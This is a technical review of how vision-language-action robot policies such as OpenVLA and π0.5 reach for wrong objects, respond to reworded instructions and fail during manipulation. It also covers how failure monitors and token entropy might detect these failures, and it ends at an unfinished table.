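The step labels record only whether a movement helped with the task, so an arm that hovers over the carrot and an arm that reaches smoothly for the eggplant instead both count as needing help. The 78% detection rate could therefore come mostly from detecting hesitation and stalls, and the transformer might still miss many of the smooth reaches for the wrong object.

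## Controlled tests of wrong objects and misread instructions

In ordinary rollouts, the instruction and the scene nearly always imply the same task, so a recording can't show which of them made the arm reach for an object. Researchers separate the two by changing one, keeping the other fixed, and watching where the arm goes. Most of these tests used continuous-output policies. The main exception is a set of experiments on OpenVLA, which depends on its instruction far more than the continuous-output policies do.

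### Familiar movements in changed scenes

In the salad dressing examples from *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou and colleagues, the arm still made its familiar movement when the bottle was gone or the instruction was a string of random letters. These are single examples, and their description doesn't name the policy, so they aren't evidence about autoregressive policies in particular.

The benchmark reports success rates for named policies. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects away from their usual positions, π0.5 still succeeded occasionally at distances of up to about 0.4 units, twice as far as OpenVLA or π0. But a success rate of zero doesn't show what the arm did, such as whether it returned to the bottle's old position or froze.

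Chen and colleagues found a more basic problem with some of the benchmark's other scores. The released code took the instruction from the name of each task file, although the changed instruction was inside the file. As a result, the policy received the original instruction both in the test that rewords it and in the one that asks for a different task. In the latter, the simulator scored the new task, so even a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed most of the changed tasks.

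With the fault corrected, Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded on 53.0% of changed tasks on Spatial, 21.2% on Goal, 17.0% on LIBERO-10 and 11.0% on Object. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, report 0% or 1% for π0.5 on every suite, and 0% for OpenVLA and π0. The uncorrected code would produce a gap like this, although other differences in set-up could contribute. Xu and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to visual shortcuts, but those scores can't support that conclusion if the policies never received the new instruction.

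The fault doesn't affect tests that only move or replace objects, because they keep the original instruction, but it could affect the nonsense-text example. If the random letters went through the same code, the policy received its usual instruction, so its usual behaviour was to be expected.

### Which object the gripper touches

Fang and colleagues gave policies no instruction at all, which avoids this uncertainty. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of LIBERO rollouts, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded in about 10% of rollouts, the score a policy would get by performing the same task every time.

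The LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps LIBERO's scenes and adds counterfactual instructions. Some ask for an object that was only part of the background in training, and others involve long tasks or objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning. The table gives average percentages over the benchmark's four suites.

| Policy | Touched the object in the instruction | Touched the training object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task |
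| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The gripper can touch both objects in one rollout. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in nearly four fifths of rollouts, so it handled the wrong object competently. A monitor designed to detect clumsy or incoherent movement would miss most of these failures.

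Removing the training object from the scene helped all three policies. On one suite, the average rate of contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training object attracts the policy. That seems right for π0, whose contact rate rose from 70.9% to 92.7%. The evidence is weaker for OpenVLA-OFT, which still missed the instructed object in 68.1% of rollouts with the training object removed. Removing an object also leaves fewer things to touch, which could account for part of the improvement.

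The instruction did have some influence on π0.5. Over 50 attempts with a counterfactual instruction, its grasps spread over both the instructed object and the training object, whereas with no instruction they centred on the training object. Fang and colleagues then tried to amplify this influence. At each step they ran the policy with the instruction and without it, and executed

$$a = a_{\text{none}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{instruction}} - a_{\text{none}})$$

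where $a_{\text{none}}$ is the movement predicted without an instruction and $\omega$ is greater than one. If the instruction had no effect, the difference in brackets would be zero and the formula would change nothing. With $\omega = 1.5$, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 40.5% of rollouts, up from 30.8%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with $\omega = 3$, so there was little influence to amplify.

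The same kind of error occurred on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two other tasks. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and the middle cup was the target in the 20 demonstrations. The gripper touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when the instruction specified the left cup and in 30% when it specified the right.

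### Ignored instructions and wrong selections

These failures could occur because the policy ignores the instruction or uses it to select the wrong learned behaviour. Imitation training allows both shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish wrong-object errors from misread instructions with 381 rollouts of π0.5 in which they changed part of the instruction or moved an object. An annotator watched each rollout and compared it with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data.

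| Suite | Rollouts | Original task | Another learned task | Mixture | Requested task, at least roughly | No coherent movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In total, 69% of rollouts followed familiar behaviour that didn't match the request, and only 4% collapsed into incoherent movement. A second annotator labelled 117 of the rollouts and, in 91% of them, agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar. Chen and colleagues chose the changes to provoke such errors, so the 69% isn't a failure rate for normal use. The share also depends on the mix of changes, and was 87% without the two kinds of change for which familiar behaviour could still be correct.

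The 44 rollouts on Goal are hard to explain if the instruction had no effect on π0.5, because the arm carried out a different learned task when only the wording changed. When the researchers altered several parts of a Goal instruction at once, 21 of 30 rollouts performed another learned task and none performed the requested one.

On the other three suites, the arm switched to another learned task in 15 of 261 rollouts and kept to the original task in 145. When the instruction gave a new destination in a Spatial scene, the arm went to the old one in all 30 rollouts. Both explanations predict this, because either the scene or the remaining familiar words could have selected the original task.

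The pattern therefore seems to depend on whether the training data required the policy to use the instruction. In Goal, the scene can't identify the task, so the policy had to use the words, which it learned to treat as a label for one of ten behaviours. In the other suites, the scene was usually enough to identify the task. Both explanations are right, but they apply to different training sets.

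Chen and colleagues also tested object tracking separately from object choice. They swapped the target with another object, moved the object now in the target's place by 10 centimetres, and left the instruction unchanged. In all nine rollouts the arm followed the wrong object to its new position, so it was using its camera and not just replaying stored coordinates. We can't tell from these nine rollouts whether the arm was drawn to the target's original place by the words of the instruction or by the layout.

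### Reading and swapping the selected task

If the instruction selects a learned behaviour, the selection should be detectable inside the network. In π0.5, a language model encodes the image and instruction as vectors, which a second network uses to produce the movement. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal rollouts in which the arm had carried out another learned task. They kept the image fixed, computed the vectors for each of the ten training instructions, and ranked the instructions by how similar their vectors were to those for the altered instruction.

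The task the arm actually carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Guessing would rank it first in four or five cases. A comparison of the words alone ranked it first in 22, so the vectors contained information about the coming error that wasn't obvious from the wording.

A further experiment replaced the vectors throughout a rollout with ones computed from another task's first image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of the 200 controls. It never completed the original task, which it completed in every control. The effect was close to all or nothing for each pair of tasks. The arm was redirected in all four attempts for 25 of the 50 pairs, and in none for 21. The result was similar for a second flow-matching policy, GR00T-N1.7 (121 of 200 rollouts).

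The swap shows that these vectors help determine where the arm goes, but they encode both the other task's image and its instruction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. A smaller test kept the image fixed and swapped in the vectors for a different instruction. This shifted a single predicted movement toward that instruction's demonstrations (a cosine similarity of 0.44, against 0.18 for the other tasks). Neither policy finished the task whose vectors it received, which is unsurprising because the vectors stayed frozen at the first image while the arm moved.

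### Retraining with different layouts

If underspecified demonstrations cause these errors, more varied ones should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real arm with the instruction "pick up the [object] and put it in the box", using four objects and 400 demonstrations per model. They trained one π0.5 model on a single layout, with 100 demonstrations per object. They trained two others on four mirrored layouts, with 25 demonstrations per object in each layout, so that the same instruction required different movements.

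| Training | Original layout | Positions absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 |
| Four layouts, matching demonstrations in the same update | 37/40 | 35/40 |

A model trained on a quarter of the single-layout data did about as badly in new positions as the model trained on all of it, so the gain came from the variety of layouts rather than the amount of data. The four layouts broke the link between an instruction and one fixed movement, but they also covered more of the table, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

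A simulated version shows how narrow the benefit can be. After similar retraining, π0.5 mostly stopped going to the old destination when the instruction gave a new one in a Spatial scene: it completed the old placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, compared with 29 of 30 for the official model. But when the instruction asked for a different object, both models still picked up the black bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data had asked for a black bowl, so nothing had taught the policy to use that word. (The two models also differed in which parts of the network the training updated.)

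### OpenVLA depends on its instruction

Every policy so far that was identified and had its movement recorded was a continuous-output policy. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the original, autoregressive OpenVLA alongside OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They placed the robot in the scene for one task, gave it the training instruction for another task from the same suite, and counted how often it completed the scene's original task. A policy that ignores its instruction should complete that task as often as it does with the correct instruction.

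The table combines their success rates, in percent, with those that Fang and colleagues measured without any instruction.

| Suite | OpenVLA: correct / wrong | OpenVLA-OFT: correct / none / wrong | π0.5: correct / none / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 85.6 / 2.4 | 96.8 / 83.2 / 74.4 | 98.8 / 68.2 / 72.4 |
| Object | 87.6 / 1.2 | 98.0 / 98.2 / 96.4 | 98.0 / 56.6 / 32.0 |
| Goal | 76.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 97.2 / 10.2 / 0.0 |
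| LIBERO-10 | 55.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 85.0 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 71.6 / 58.0 |

OpenVLA lost nearly all its success on every suite when given a wrong instruction. A wrong instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on Object and LIBERO-10, and it needed the right one only on Goal. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another benchmark built on LIBERO, concluded from tests with blank instructions that fine-tuned VLAs "degenerate into vision-action models". Li and colleagues point out that this can be true of a policy on some suites and false on others. It isn't true of the original OpenVLA on any of the four.

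On Object, π0.5 completed the original task in 56.6% of rollouts with no instruction but in only 32.0% with a wrong one. The two figures come from different laboratories, but the gap suggests that the wrong instruction steered the policy away from its usual target.

Li and colleagues scored only the original task, so OpenVLA's near-zero scores don't show whether it carried out the other instruction competently or moved aimlessly. The other task was always possible in the Spatial and Goal scenes but never in the LIBERO-10 scenes, which lacked the objects it required. The requested item was absent from four of the ten Object scenes, but restricting the test to the other six gave almost the same result (2.0%).

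The two policies are built on the same language model and use the same training data, but OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's own position, predicts several movements at once, and outputs continuous values. Li and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their results don't show which ones made the policies behave so differently. Xu and colleagues suggest that a continuous action network easily learns visual shortcuts because it starts from random weights and learns from data in which images vary much more than instructions. This would explain the difference, but it is still a hypothesis, and the wrist camera is an equally plausible cause.

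OpenVLA-OFT's behavior is therefore weak evidence of how OpenVLA responds to instructions. The policies that reach for a familiar object in LIBERO-CF can often complete a LIBERO task without an instruction. OpenVLA's errors are more likely to involve words that it uses but misinterprets.

Software differences can also distort comparisons between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT requires a modified version of a standard library, which has the same version number as the ordinary one. When Li and colleagues ran the original OpenVLA with the modified library, its success rate on Spatial fell to 30.0% over 20 rollouts, although there was no error message and the movements looked plausible. The modification lets the model use later words in the input when processing earlier ones, which OpenVLA was not trained to do.

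### The cost of one paraphrase

OpenVLA's dependence on the instruction has a price. Each LIBERO version of the policy learned from exactly ten instructions, one per task, and Li and colleagues found that rewording them cut success on Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. A language model wrote the paraphrases and another checked them. The damage depended on the kind of change:

| Change to the instruction | OpenVLA's success on Spatial |
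| --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% |
| Synonyms | 70.8% |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | 56.8% |
| New sentence structure | 37.6% |

One restructured instruction replaced "pick up the black bowl" with "there is a black bowl", and the command to place it on the plate with "its new spot is on the plate". A person would understand this easily. But one of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases in the study had changed the task. Excluding those reduced the average loss from a paraphrase on Spatial only slightly, from 38.0 points to 35.7.

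The failures weren't due to a lack of manipulation skill. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations with 210 different instruction phrasings. It then succeeded in 83.6% of rollouts with a paraphrase, and did equally well on phrasings kept out of training. A control model given the same extra training with only the original wording succeeded in 50.8%. The retrained policy still relied on its instruction, since it completed the original task in 2.8% of rollouts when given the wrong one.

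Continuous-output policies lost much less when instructions were paraphrased. On Goal, the only suite where OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a clear loss, they dropped 10.4 and 7.2 points, respectively, compared with 36.8 for OpenVLA.

Extra words can also do harm even when they contain useful advice. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran 133 failed episodes of π0 with a sentence or two added about how to avoid the error. Only 17.3% succeeded, compared with 36.1% on a plain retry with new random noise. However, the reruns with advice reused the noise from the failed episodes, which put them at a disadvantage. A better comparison is with deliberately reversed advice, which led to success in 11.3% of episodes. The difference between 17.3% and 11.3% is small enough to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that language may serve mainly to identify the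 task, which matches the behaviour of π0.5 on Goal.

OpenVLA's success rates don't show what the arm did when given a paraphrased instruction. Spatial scenes contain two black bowls, so the arm could have moved smoothly to the wrong one because the policy misread the phrase, but a hesitant or aimless arm would have produced the same rates.

### Disagreement between wordings as a warning

If rewording an instruction changes the movement a policy predicts, that may be a sign that the policy will fail. Li and colleagues tested this idea on OpenVLA-OFT. At each new prediction, they ran the policy on the training instruction and three paraphrases, and measured how much the four predicted movements differed. They executed only the movement for the training instruction.

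Their first result showed the problem with episode length. Successful Spatial rollouts ended after a median of 13 predictions and failed ones after 28, and the number of predictions alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. Over whole rollouts, disagreement between wordings had an AUROC of 0.836, and consistency between consecutive predictions had an AUROC of 1.000. Over the first five predictions, which every rollout included, these fell to 0.480 and 0.629. With only 14 failures among 500 rollouts, neither differed reliably from guessing.

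Li and colleagues then added a mug to the scene as a distraction, which produced 51 failures. Over the first five predictions, disagreement between wordings was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60, and three other signals stayed between 0.51 and 0.52. To keep rollout length from affecting the results at later stages, they compared only the rollouts still running at a given point. By about the twelfth prediction, consistency between movements and sensitivity to noise inside the network had reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. Many of the easy successes had already finished by then, so these figures apply mostly to slow rollouts.

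This method would miss the errors of a policy that ignores its instruction. Such a policy will produce the same movement for every wording, so the four predictions would agree while the arm reached for the wrong object. Li and colleagues didn't include token entropy in the comparison, and OpenVLA-OFT has no token entropy to measure.

### Token probabilities under a changed instruction

Li and colleagues used OpenVLA's token probabilities to choose between wordings of an instruction, not to detect failures. At each step they ran the policy on several wordings and executed the movement whose seven tokens had the highest average log-probability. If the policy were more confident on wordings it interpreted more accurately, this rule should have favoured the training wording.

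Given the training wording and three paraphrases, the rule picked the training wording on 37% of steps, only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. To compare this with an AUROC, suppose the three paraphrases are equally likely to be picked and the choice follows Luce's rule, in which each option's probability is proportional to a fixed weight. The rule would then pick the training wording over a single paraphrase about 64% of the time.

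On the other 63% of steps, at least one paraphrase produced tokens at least as probable as those for the training wording. OpenVLA can therefore be just as confident under a wording that nearly halves its success when used for a whole episode. Those confident movements weren't necessarily all wrong, because many steps in a rollout call for the same movement whatever the wording, and a high probability is appropriate there.

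Choosing the paraphrase with the highest confidence out of three, with the training wording left out, gave a success rate of 57.6%, compared with 47.6% for keeping a single paraphrase throughout. Confidence may have helped a little, but part of the ten-point gain could have come from switching between paraphrases. In a separate test that drew wordings at random, switching at every step also did better than keeping one for the whole episode, because a bad wording then affected only one movement.

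Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that paraphrases do make OpenVLA less certain. When they sampled four movements from the policy's probabilities and executed the most central one, success rose from 47.6% to 58.0% with a paraphrase but hardly changed with the training wording. If a paraphrase left nearly all the probability on one token at every position, the four samples would almost always match the usual choice, and sampling couldn't help. So the probabilities must have been noticeably spread out at some steps, and a good entropy score might detect those steps.

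The most striking figure comes from the start of the extra training. On recorded demonstrations, OpenVLA's loss was 0.0002 with the training wording and 2.68 with a paraphrase. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.07 for the demonstrator's token, so the paraphrase made the policy's predictions very poor. But the loss doesn't reveal how confident those poor predictions were:

| Probabilities under the paraphrase | Loss | Token probability | Token entropy (nats) |
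| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 on the demonstrator's token, 0.93 on another | about 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 on each of about 14 tokens, including the demonstrator's | about 2.7 | 0.07 | about 2.7 |

The first row would be a confident error, while the second would be easy to flag. The figure also comes from states in the demonstrations, not from states the robot reached after misreading its instruction.

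If a policy reaches for the wrong object because it ignores the instruction, its token probabilities can't reveal the error. If the instruction instead selects among learned behaviours, an unfamiliar request might resemble two of them about equally, which would split the probability over the first few tokens before the arm settles into one. The second explanation is more likely for OpenVLA, which depends strongly on its instruction, so a monitor may briefly be able to detect the error at the start of the reach.

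A smooth reach for the wrong object suggests low entropy but doesn't prove it. When two movements are nearly tied, small changes in the image can flip the choice from one step to the next, so the arm would tend to waver. But under greedy decoding, a token with a probability of 0.40 beats one with 0.38 and produces exactly the same movement as it would at 0.97. The films and contact counts from LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-CF and the π0.5 probes can't distinguish these cases, and Li and colleagues report token probabilities by wording, not by which object the arm then grasped.

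## Failure surveys: missed grasps, stalls and drift during execution

A policy can head for the right object and still miss the grasp, drop what it picked up or put it down in the wrong place. Several groups have sorted such failures by type, either by watching recordings or by having a simulator check each stage of the task. None of their surveys recorded token probabilities, and most of the policies they tested produce continuous output. But the surveys show which failures are common, and so which ones a monitor based on token probabilities would have to detect.

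### Where OpenVLA's attempts break down

In *PACE-Bench*, Ta and Le (2026) ran three policies from the same 380 starting arrangements in LIBERO. The autoregressive policies OpenVLA and UniVLA failed in 110 and 35 of them, and π0.5, a continuous-output policy, failed in 10. The simulator tracks every object, so software can check whether the gripper came near the object, touched it, grasped it, held on, let go and left it at the goal. For each failed episode, the software recorded the first required stage the policy missed.

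| First missing stage | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Contact | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Grasp | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Release | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement | 33 | 14 | 5 |
| Unclassifiable | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| All failures | 110 | 35 | 10 |

In about half of OpenVLA's failures (56 of 110), the robot never grasped an object it had to move. If the gripper closed on air beside a bowl and then moved to the plate, the episode would count as missing either contact or grasp. Those two categories contain 37 failures, so this error probably accounts for at most about a third of the total, unless many of the unclassifiable episodes also involved it.

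The 19 approach failures are harder to interpret because the label would cover an arm that freezes, one that wanders off and one that reaches smoothly for a different object. The policy's token probabilities could be very different in these three cases.

Drops immediately after a grasp were rare. Of 286 grasps by OpenVLA, 285 lasted at least ten control steps, or half a second. A bowl that falls later, on the way to the plate, may appear in the table as a placement failure, because the robot has already held it long enough to pass the check.

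The mix of failures changes as policies improve. UniVLA solved 97 episodes that OpenVLA failed, and OpenVLA solved 22 that UniVLA failed. Failures before or during the grasp account for 60% of the net difference of 75 episodes. Placement failures are the largest category for UniVLA and π0.5, although π0.5 failed too rarely for its counts to be very informative. The mix of errors on a stronger policy could therefore differ from the one a monitor was tuned on with OpenVLA.

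### Missed grasps and what follows them

The example of the empty gripper moving to the plate comes from *LIBERO-RECOVER*, which collected 2,178 failure states from rollouts of six policies, including OpenVLA. The paper doesn't name the policy in that episode. It presents the episode alongside another in which the instruction was to open the top drawer of a cabinet. The arm never got an effective hold on the drawer but still made a placing movement near a plate.

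Other episodes begin after something has already gone wrong. In one, an orange juice container had fallen on its side. The policy tried to grasp it as if it were upright, missed, and tried again several times while the gripper strayed further from the target. The same thing happened with a moka pot on its side. In another, a bowl lay against the cream cheese that the robot was supposed to pick up. The policy reached straight for the cheese and kept hitting the bowl instead of moving it aside first. These policies had trained on demonstrations of recovery as well as ordinary ones, so a lack of recovery examples can't fully explain the failures.

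π0-FAST is the only policy with action tokens among the six that the benchmark scored. Its success rate fell as recovery required more steps:

| What recovery required | π0-FAST's success rate, lowest to highest suite |
| --- | --- |
| Trying the same action again | 24.5–56.9% |
| Adapting the action to an object that has moved | 10.8–41.7% |
| Restoring the object to a usable state first | 5.6–35.2% |
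| Clearing away something else first | 0–12.2% |

If π0-FAST still gives its tokens high probability in the states of the last row, those are confident failures by any definition. The benchmark saves its failure states, so anyone could check this by logging the token probabilities in them.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, counted failures on a cheap real arm with imprecise motors. They tested ACT and three VLAs (SmolVLA, π0.5 and Wall-X) on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and inserting a pen into a holder. Each policy had 80 attempts. ACT, SmolVLA and π0.5 output continuous movements, and the study recorded no action probabilities for any of the four policies.

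| | ACT | SmolVLA | Wall-X | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed episodes | 53 | 54 | 39 | 35 |
| Unstable grasp | 50 | 50 | 39 | 32 |
| Repeated motion without progress | 49 | 51 | 39 | 32 |
| Continuing as if an earlier step had worked | 52 | 38 | 24 | 16 |
| Misalignment | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Recoveries / chances to recover | 2/31 | 1/31 | 8/39 | 8/26 |

Yu and Qiu's third type of error, state mismatch, includes starting the transport movement after a failed grasp. State mismatch occurred in 130 of the 181 failures. It was least common in π0.5, which also recovered most often.

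Missed grasps were also the most common of ten failure categories in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied longer tasks. Eight robotics experts reviewed 500 recordings of a policy built on π0.5 attempting 50 simulated household chores, ten times each. Most of the missed grasps involved objects with no clear place to grip, such as a book lying flat on a table, which the robot had to slide to the edge before picking up.

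Some of the other errors in these recordings were competent movements made at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The robot would pick up an object in each hand before turning to the closed cabinet where they belonged, leaving no hand free to open it. In another recording, it carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) tests OpenVLA-OFT, π0, ACT and the diffusion policy RDT-1B, and reports near-miss grasps, early releases and gradual drift over long tasks on a real two-armed robot. None of the four policies outputs token probabilities.

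### How far to trust the labels

A label describes what an observer or a program noticed, and one episode can fit several labels. Yu and Qiu write that each failure received one main label, but their counts add up to 489 labels for 181 failures. In the snack-packing task, all 59 failures were labeled with an unstable grasp, a repeated motion and a state mismatch. These labels can't show which error came first or whether one caused another.

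The counting method can also change how errors rank by frequency. Rasouli and colleagues found that collisions were more common than steps done in the wrong order when they counted each type of error at most once per chore, but less common when they counted every occurrence.

Ta and Le's rules are consistent, but nobody has checked them against human judgments. Their labels follow the order of stages in the task, which isn't always the order of events. Suppose a robot knocks over a bottle while reaching for a bowl, then grasps the bowl but fails to place it on a plate. The label would be "placement", even if the bottle caused the failure by blocking the plate.

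Checks based on the final state miss any error the robot later recovers from. In an example from Rasouli and colleagues, the robot dropped a mixer on its way to the cabinet but still got it inside, so the benchmark counted that goal as achieved. If the policy's probabilities had reacted to the drop, that reaction would look like a false alarm in an analysis based on final outcomes.

Knowing the outcome also biases annotators. An annotator who sees that an episode failed will look for an error and blame a wobble that nobody would mention in a successful episode. To find out whether wobbles predict failure, annotators would have to label successful episodes in the same way, ideally without knowing how any episode ended.

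*LIBERO-RECOVER* offers a better way to determine when a failure occurs. In one episode, GR00T, a flow-matching policy, had to stack one bowl on another. The researchers saved the simulator's state every 20 control steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. It completed the task from the first two states but none of the later ones. If the policy were restarted many times from each state, its success rate would directly estimate the value function, and researchers could plot this estimate beside the token probabilities of an autoregressive policy. The published example is a single episode, chosen as an illustration.

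### Erratic failures and consistent ones

The surveys sort failures by what happened to the object, while *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by what a monitor could observe in the policy's predictions. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, for instance by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a task-progression failure, the policy's predictions are consistent but the task doesn't advance, as when the robot stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind.

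They tested it on diffusion policies, which predict a chunk of $h$ movements, execute the first $k$, and then predict a new chunk from the latest observation. With the usual settings of $h = 16$ and $k = 8$, the second half of each chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the next. The detector for erratic failures, STAC, draws a batch of samples from each of the two predictions and measures the statistical distance between them over those shared moments. It adds up the distances as the episode proceeds:

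$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right), \qquad t = jk$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the earlier prediction for the shared time steps, $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is the later one and $\hat{D}$ is the estimated distance. Comparing whole distributions prevents some false alarms, because a policy that assigns two routes equal probability may sample "left" and then "right" even though its distribution hasn't changed.

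STAC raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts. The total never falls, so a successful rollout triggers an alarm only if its final total exceeds the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate in familiar conditions is therefore at most 5%. STAC has no similar guarantee for detecting failures.

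Sentinel detects task-progression failures with a general vision-language model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model receives a video of the episode so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average, which Agia and colleagues considered acceptable because a robot that is making no progress rarely needs an immediate stop. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

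Failures were provoked by changing the size of a box that two robots had to close, or by moving an object that the robots had to cover. Each cell gives the share of failures detected, followed by the share of successes wrongly flagged as failures.

| Monitor | Erratic failures, closing a box | Task-progression failures, closing a box | Task-progression failures, covering an object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
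| STAC | 99% / 6% | 65% / 3% | 12% / 7% |
| Vision-language model | 77% / 9% | 88% / 11% | 85% / 7% |
| Sentinel (either one) | 100% / 13% | 96% / 14% | 88% / 11% |
| Spread of sampled actions | 26% / 4% | 25% / 0% | 0% / 23% |

STAC detected nearly all the erratic failures but only 44% of the task-progression failures across the two tasks. In a real-world test where a robot had to push a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and the vision-language model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

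The two kinds of failure overlap more than the column headings suggest. Agia and colleagues grouped most episodes by the change that provoked them, and chose changes that mainly led to one kind of failure. STAC's 65% in the middle column may mean that many of those failures were partly erratic. The running total also favours STAC whenever failures last longer than successes. But STAC missed 88% of the failures in covering an object, so length can't be the main explanation there. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) cautions that the two categories may not cover every failure.

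### What carries over to action tokens

Token entropy doesn't reliably distinguish erratic failures from consistent ones, because it measures how spread out a prediction is at one moment, while STAC measures how much predictions change over time. Suppose a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.97 and "right" 0.03, then reverses them at its next prediction. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.13 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 3.27 nats. A policy that stays evenly split between left and right has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a divergence of zero.

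Sentinel's results support the distinction. The spread of sampled actions, the nearest equivalent to token entropy in a diffusion policy, detected only 26% of the erratic failures, while STAC detected 99%. So erratic failures can also be confident failures, at least for this kind of policy. The spread also did poorly when the robots had to push a T-shaped block, because it was large in successes as well as failures.

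STAC doesn't transfer directly to OpenVLA, because OpenVLA predicts one movement at a time and its consecutive predictions never cover the same moment. Comparing neighbouring steps would probably miss many failures, since the image barely changes between them. Agia and colleagues saw this effect in the block-pushing task, where STAC's detection rate fell from 95% to 61% when the policy made a new prediction every two steps instead of every eight. π0-FAST is a better candidate because it predicts movements in chunks, which overlap if the robot executes only part of each one.

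Later results for VLAs are weaker than Sentinel's. When Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, agreement between consecutive actions predicted early in an episode was not reliably better than chance at identifying failures. OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO-10, where the arm usually freezes or shakes, seem to include both types that Sentinel distinguishes.

### Failures that an outside viewer misses

A separate model that watches the robot doesn't depend on the policy's confidence, so it could catch failures that token probabilities miss. In Sentinel's box task, such a model detected 77% of erratic failures and 88% of failures to make progress. Agia and colleagues explain that erratic movements are visually subtle, while a robot that stalls or drifts away is obviously failing.

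The model judging an episode also needs to see all of it. Given only the latest image, GPT-4o judged every box-closing episode a failure, including the successful ones. Even with video, the choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful episodes when the task was to cover an object, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 65% of successful box-closing episodes.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to recognise robot failures. They made most of the training failures by altering successful recordings. In simulation, they kept the gripper from closing, made it miss slightly, sent it to the wrong object or changed where the object ended up. With real recordings, they changed the instruction so it no longer matched the movement, or replaced the final image with the first so nothing seemed to have happened.

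Guardian judges a movement by comparing images from before and after it. The table gives Guardian's and GPT-4o's accuracy on three sets of real recordings.

| Test set | Guardian, movements | GPT-4o, movements | Guardian, written plans | GPT-4o, written plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% | not tested | not tested |

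Guardian did worst on movements in UR5-Fail, where the robot ran a learned policy on its own. In the RoboFail recordings, a person operated the robot. The failures that policies produce may therefore be harder to recognise than staged ones, although the test sets also differ in their tasks and cameras. Using Sentinel's video prompt with GPT-4o didn't help, as accuracy on movements stayed at 80% on RoboFail and fell from 79% to 66% on RoboVQA.

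Images from before and after a movement are well suited to finding a misplaced object, but they can't show shaking or a drop the robot has since corrected. A policy's token probabilities at each step might reveal these problems, so the two could complement each other.

### What token entropy should do in each failure

The predictions below describe how token entropy should behave in each type of failure. They are inferred from how an autoregressive policy works when it receives only the current image, as OpenVLA does. None of the surveys measured entropy by failure type, so the last column gives the closest available evidence.

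| Failure | Expected token entropy | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
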